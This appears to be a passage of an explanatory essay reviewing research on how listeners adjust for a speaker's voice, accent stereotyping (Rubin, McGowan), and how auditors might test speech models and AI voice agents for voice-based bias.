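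Magnuson, Nusbaum and colleagues (2021) explain in *Talker familiarity and the accommodation of talker variability* that speakers differ in their formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. A child's formants are higher than a man's, so the same sound can be one vowel from a child and a different vowel from a man. Listeners therefore have to take the speaker into account to recognise the word.

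### Judging a word while ignoring the voice

Mullennix and Pisoni (1990), in *Stimulus variability and processing dependencies in speech perception*, tested whether people can ignore a voice when only the word matters. They played 72 American students words such as "bad" and "pad" and had them press one of two buttons as fast as possible. The buttons stood for "b" and "p" in the word task, and for male and female in the voice task. In the control sets, the irrelevant attribute stayed the same; for example, one man might say both words. In the mixed sets, it varied at random. Anyone who could ignore the irrelevant attribute would be equally fast in both kinds of set.

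The students were slower in the mixed sets, whichever task they were doing. Their responses in the control sets took about half a second, and these are the average delays that the mixed sets added:

| Mixed set | Delay when judging the word | Delay when judging the voice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words, 2 voices | 58 ms | 24 ms |
| 4 words, 4 voices | 94 ms | 77 ms |
| 8 words, 8 voices | 117 ms | 71 ms |
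| 16 words, 16 voices | 160 ms | 92 ms |

Mullennix and Pisoni concluded that listeners process voice and words together, and that the voice disrupts word judgments more than the reverse. The second conclusion is less secure because the larger sets had more words as well as more voices, so students judging words also had more words to sort. In a second experiment, with 80 people, the researchers increased either the number of voices or the number of words, but not both. Sixteen voices saying two words delayed word judgments by 31 milliseconds, while two voices saying sixteen words delayed them by 127. The difference between the tasks was also inconsistent. With two words and two voices, the delays were 33 and 21 milliseconds in the two groups that judged words, and 6 and 51 in the two groups that judged voices.

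On average, the students pressed the correct button more than 96% of the time in every condition. With these clear recordings, a changing voice slowed them down but caused hardly any errors. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, however, people recognised fewer words when the speaker kept changing, and this drop was larger when the sound was distorted.

### Familiar voices

Knowing a speaker's voice can help listeners identify words, which would not happen if they discarded the voice before identifying the words. In *Speech perception as a talker-contingent process*, Nygaard, Sommers and Pisoni (1993) trained two groups of people for nine days to name ten speakers by their voices. Both groups then identified new words at four levels of background noise. One group heard the speakers it had learned and the other heard strangers. The group that heard familiar speakers did better, and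 practice can't explain this because both groups had the same training. But fewer than half of the trainees learned to name the voices with 70% accuracy, so the benefit may be limited to people who are good at learning voices.

Magnuson and colleagues used voices that people knew far better. They recorded Japanese families and had family members identify syllables in noise. People did best with their own relatives, less well with speakers they had learned to identify in the laboratory, and worst with strangers. In another experiment, 14 adults pressed a key whenever they heard a particular syllable. They were slower when the voice kept switching between two speakers, even when the speakers were their own spouse and child.

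Researchers disagree about whether listeners recalibrate whenever the speaker changes or compare each new sound with remembered examples, which include the voices that produced them. In both theories, listeners use the voice to identify the words, so an auditor does not need to choose between them. Knowing the sounds of a language also helps people process voices in that language, according to the review in *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Processing Phonetic Variability Between Talkers*.

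### The same consonant from a man and a woman

The consonants "s" and "sh" are both hisses, but "s" is higher. Women's hisses are also higher than men's on average, so a hiss midway between the two consonants is fairly high for a man and fairly low for a woman. In 1996 Elizabeth Strand and Keith Johnson made a series of sounds running from "s" to "sh" and combined them with male and female voices. Listeners were more likely to hear a sound as "s" when it was combined with a man's voice than with a woman's.

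Reese and Reinisch replicated this in *Noise does not affect weighing of speaker information in spoken-word recognition*. They recorded a man and a woman saying words such as *senken* ("to sink") and *schenken* ("to give"), then replaced the first consonant in both voices with sounds from the same series, which ran from "s" to "sh". Thirty speakers of Austrian German chose which word they heard. The researchers' estimates imply that listeners heard a consonant from the middle of the series as "sh" about 60% of the time in the woman's voice and 42% in the man's. Background noise did not noticeably change the size of this effect.

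With only one man and one woman, the effect could come from another difference between their voices. Experiments with faces deal with this better because the sound can stay the same while the face changes. *Auditory–visual integration of talker gender in vowel perception* (Johnson, D'Imperio and Strand, 1999) found that showing a man's or a woman's face moved the boundary between two vowels, roughly those of "look" and "luck". Preliminary results in *The role of visual information in speaker normalization of fricatives* (Strand, 1995), which used "sod" and "shod", suggested that faces affected what people heard when the voice was ambiguous in gender.

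Men and women do produce the consonants differently, and a listener who allows for this will usually get the word right, so these listeners were not being unfair. Allowing for a speaker's background can do more harm when the listener is wrong about how the speaker talks.

### One lecture and two faces

In 1992 the communication researcher Donald Rubin (not the statistician of the same name who worked with Greiner) played American undergraduates the same short lecture, recorded by a native speaker of American English. Some saw a photograph of an Asian instructor and others saw a photograph of a white one. The students who saw the Asian instructor reported a stronger foreign accent and tended to do worse on a test in which they filled in words missing from a transcript.

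The comprehension result is less certain than the accent result. Rubin has since written that comprehension fell significantly across his studies, but *Social Expectation Improves Speech Perception in Noise* (McGowan, 2015) notes that the difference in the 1992 test scores was not statistically significant.

Rubin and Okim Kang later named the effect reverse linguistic stereotyping. Beliefs about a speaker's group change how the speech seems to sound, whereas in ordinary linguistic stereotyping the way someone speaks prompts beliefs about their group. Lei and colleagues (2025) summarise a 2009 experiment in *Neural mechanisms of face cue predictability*, in which Kang and Rubin again paired speech from native speakers of American English with two faces. After seeing an Asian face, listeners rated the speech as more accented and the speaker as a less effective teacher.

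Other researchers have reproduced the accent ratings but doubt that the face changes what people hear. They blended American and Chinese-accented recordings of "cancer", "theater" and "thousand", and 24 students rated the blended words while looking at a face. With the first face they saw, the students rated the words as more accented if the face was Asian, but the pattern reversed when they rated the same words with the other face. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the photographs with dubbed videos, which made the purpose of the experiment less obvious.

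The same team used a second test, which students could less easily influence by guessing what the researchers wanted. Hearing an accented word many times makes the next word sound less accented. If an Asian face really made an ambiguous word sound accented, repeating the word with that face should have had the same effect, but it did not. The students' ratings may therefore reflect how they interpreted the speech or what they thought the researchers wanted.

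Rubin thought that prejudice makes listeners understand less, and the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green added that they put less effort into listening. McGowan suggested instead that Rubin's students expected a Chinese accent when they saw an Asian face, and that hearing an American accent then hindered them. To separate the two explanations, he used a speaker with a Chinese accent.

McGowan analysed transcriptions by 78 students, who listened to 60 sentences against a babble of other voices. Each student saw a Chinese face, a white face or a plain silhouette. He scored only the last word of each sentence.

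| Recording | Picture | If prejudice reduces effort | If expectations guide hearing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | Asian face | Worse than with a white face | Worse than with a white face | Sounds more accented, perhaps harder to understand |
| Chinese-accented | Chinese face | Worse than with a silhouette | Better than with a silhouette | Slightly better, not significant |
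| Chinese-accented | White face | Same as with a silhouette | Worse than with a silhouette | Slightly worse, by an even smaller margin |

In the clearest result, listeners' odds of getting a word right were about a third lower with the white face than with the Chinese one (p = 0.018), the opposite of what prejudice should produce. But the results with the silhouette were too close to those with either face to establish whether the Chinese face helped, the white face hindered, or both.

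McGowan had also expected a larger benefit for people who knew the accent well. The 28 Chinese American students he recruited to test this transcribed more words correctly than the other 50, but the face made about as much difference to both groups. People with little experience of Chinese accents may have relied on a stereotype, which seems to have been accurate enough to help.

The experiment is good evidence that expectations matter, but it doesn't show that prejudice has no effect. Students who have to type what they hear have a reason to listen closely, whereas students in a lecture can stop trying. McGowan also used one voice and one photograph of each kind. Even if his explanation is right, students may find an Asian American instructor with a standard accent harder to follow because they expect her to sound foreign.

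### Consequences for the comparison with résumés

Swapping the name on a résumé leaves every other word unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the employer may understand those words differently when the name changes, but the employer and the researcher can still agree on which words are on the page. A change of voice, however, can change which words the listener hears. A landlord may mishear one caller but not another who read the same line.

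This also complicates the division of a voice's total effect into recognition errors and everything else, because recognition errors may reflect prejudice as well as technical faults. A listener may mishear a caller because of a stereotype about the caller's group. On Greiner and Rubin's account, such a mishearing would be discrimination, because it depends on perceiving the group.

The people who check an auditor's recordings have expectations too. Vaughn and Baese-Berk note in *Effects of talker order on accent ratings* that researchers often treat accent ratings as stable properties of a speaker, although earlier work found that they vary with task order and how the speech is presented. In *Ratings of L2 oral performance in English*, Kang treats the influence of raters' backgrounds and stereotypes on spoken English scores as error because it is unrelated to the speaker's ability. A rater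 who knows that a recording is supposed to sound Nigerian may report a Nigerian accent that the cloning software has mostly removed, and so pass a faulty recording.

An auditor can reduce this risk by hiding the labels, showing no faces or names, and playing the recordings in a different random order to each rater. Transcripts also help, because the auditor can compare them with the script. These steps don't remove the influence of the voice itself. The people who rated Wright's three dialects saw no face and still found the same woman less trustworthy in one of them.

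Choosing different raters does not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region, while Zhong and colleagues sought listeners from the speakers' own regions. Both choices are reasonable, but they could lead to different judgments of the same recording.

For the same reason, a comparison between a model and "human performance" has no neutral listener to serve as the standard. Suppose that a speech model and two groups of people transcribe the same sentences in two accents, with these results:

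| Words recognised | Leeds accent | Lagos accent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Listeners from Leeds | 96% | 84% | 12 |
| Listeners from Lagos | 87% | 95% | −8 |

The model has a slightly smaller gap than the listeners from Leeds, but it does badly on an accent that the listeners from Lagos find easy. Averaging the two groups would only hide the choice of comparison group, since the average depends on how many listeners come from each city.

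An auditor testing word recognition can avoid the problem by using the script as the standard. If the caller said "flat", that is the correct answer whether or not listeners heard it. There is no such standard for how strong an accent is or how competent a caller sounds. Human ratings of those qualities can show how a particular group of listeners reacts, but a model that agrees with the ratings may simply share those listeners' prejudices.

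### Whether speech models mix voice and words

The words of a passage clearly affect how some speech models judge the speaker. For example, models have inferred gender or accent from the topic. There is less evidence about whether a model's impression of the speaker changes the words it recognises. Higher error rates for some accents don't establish that it does, because they can arise without any such impression.

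The button-pressing experiment would not transfer well to speech models. A model takes about the same time to process an easy recording as a hard one of equal length, and if each recording has its own session, no previous voice can interfere. The other experiments are easier to adapt.

An auditor could make a series of consonants that changes gradually from the "s" in "sip" to the "sh" in "ship", join each one to the rest of the word in a male and a female voice, and measure the probability that the model assigns to each word. If the point at which "ship" becomes more likely differs between the voices, the model is using the voice to interpret the consonant. Any recogniser has to make some such adjustment to work well for both men and women, so the difference would not be a sign of bias.

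To test whether familiarity with a voice helps the model, the auditor could play half a minute of speech before each question, either from the same speaker or from another speaker with the same accent. If the model made fewer errors after hearing the same speaker, that would mean it had adapted to the voice, as Nygaard's trained listeners did.

A version of Rubin's experiment would be the most informative test of stereotyping, because the recording stays the same. The auditor would submit it with a note that the speaker grew up in Shanghai, with a note that she grew up in Chicago, and with no note. Any consistent difference between the transcripts that exceeds the variation between repeated runs must come from the note. The test needs recordings of both an American and a Chinese-accented speaker. If the Shanghai note increased errors for both, the model would be associating the group with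 poor speech. If it increased errors for the American speaker but reduced them for the Chinese-accented one, the model would be using the note as McGowan's students seem to have used the face.

A written note is a cruder signal than a voice, and a model may recognise the test from it, as models did with applications that differed only in a name. Instead of using a note, the auditor could look inside the model for a representation of the speaker's accent, change it, and see whether the transcript changes. But providers of commercial models rarely give the access this requires.

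How much a model mixes the two probably varies. Ultravox behaved much like a cascaded system in Billa's tests, so it probably mixes them very little. Models that agreed less closely with their cascades could be mixing the two in ways nobody has measured.

### Hearing one's own question in another voice

In a user study published in April 2026, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used voice conversion to change how people experience a speech model. Twenty-four participants each read scripted questions aloud in four situations. They heard the exchange in their own voice and in two converted voices, a man's and a woman's, and rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, acceptability and trust. Another 19 people only listened to recorded exchanges between the system and somebody else.

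The answers did not depend on the participant's voice. Two people had chosen answers that seemed either benign or potentially concerning from the models' output in advance, and the researchers assigned them at random. Participants who heard themselves in a converted voice rated benign answers higher than the observers did, both for acceptability (3.73 versus 3.27) and for trust (3.51 versus 3.06).

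Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues attribute these differences to voice conversion, but they compared the converted-voice condition with the observers rather than with the own-voice condition. People may be more forgiving of an answer when they asked the question themselves, whatever voice they hear it in. The differences are also only moderately reliable (p = 0.018 and 0.033). The researchers made twelve comparisons with the observers (two conditions, three ratings and two kinds of answer), and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

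The researchers wanted to know whether people would be more accepting of concerning answers when they experienced them in a converted voice, and found no significant difference overall. On housing questions, people in converted voices were much less accepting, with an average rating of 1.17, compared with 2.60 for people in their own voices and 3.44 for observers. Being treated badly as a tenant may well feel worse than watching it happen to someone else. But housing was one of eight topics in an exploratory analysis, and an average of 1.17 could come from as few as six ratings.

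Participants also reported moderately more empathy with other kinds of speakers (3.53 out of 5), but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of that was politeness. They held the AI less responsible than the observers did (2.40 compared with 3.31).

These ratings do not measure bias in a model, because the researchers chose which answer went with which voice. One participant wrote that the AI "was more gentle because I had a more feminine voice", and another thought it responded better to male voices and took them more seriously. The voice had no influence on the answers. Participants noticed real differences between them and supplied a cause, much as Rubin's students supplied an accent.

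Participants' comments can help an auditor decide what to look for, but they cannot show that a model treats some callers worse than others. Participants might have formed the same impressions from answers that varied by chance.

### AI callers with male and female voices

One experiment reverses the roles by having AI callers speak and people react. Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* starts from earlier findings of a gender gap in political persuasion. Men and women have different voices but also tend to argue differently, so a study of human speakers can't easily separate the two. The researchers had AI agents hold live phone conversations with 4,300 people and try to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same prompt, and each got a male or female voice at random.

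The voice made no overall difference to how persuasive the agents were. But the project page, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. Only about half of the participants would have heard a female voice, and only some of those would have heard it take such a position, so this finding is based on far fewer than 4,300 people.

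Unlike Baugh, the agents had no expectations that could affect the calls. However, the design holds only the instructions constant, not the words. If people interrupt a female voice more often or ask it harder questions, the agent will respond with different arguments, and the two conversations may have little in common by the end. The experiment still measures the total effect of the voice, including its effect on how the other person behaves.

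Researchers could find out how much of the penalty came from the sound of the voice by giving transcripts of the calls to new participants without revealing which voice the agent had used. If transcripts of the female-voiced calls were as persuasive as the others, the penalty came from hearing a woman make the arguments. If they were less persuasive, the people on the telephone had changed what the agent said.
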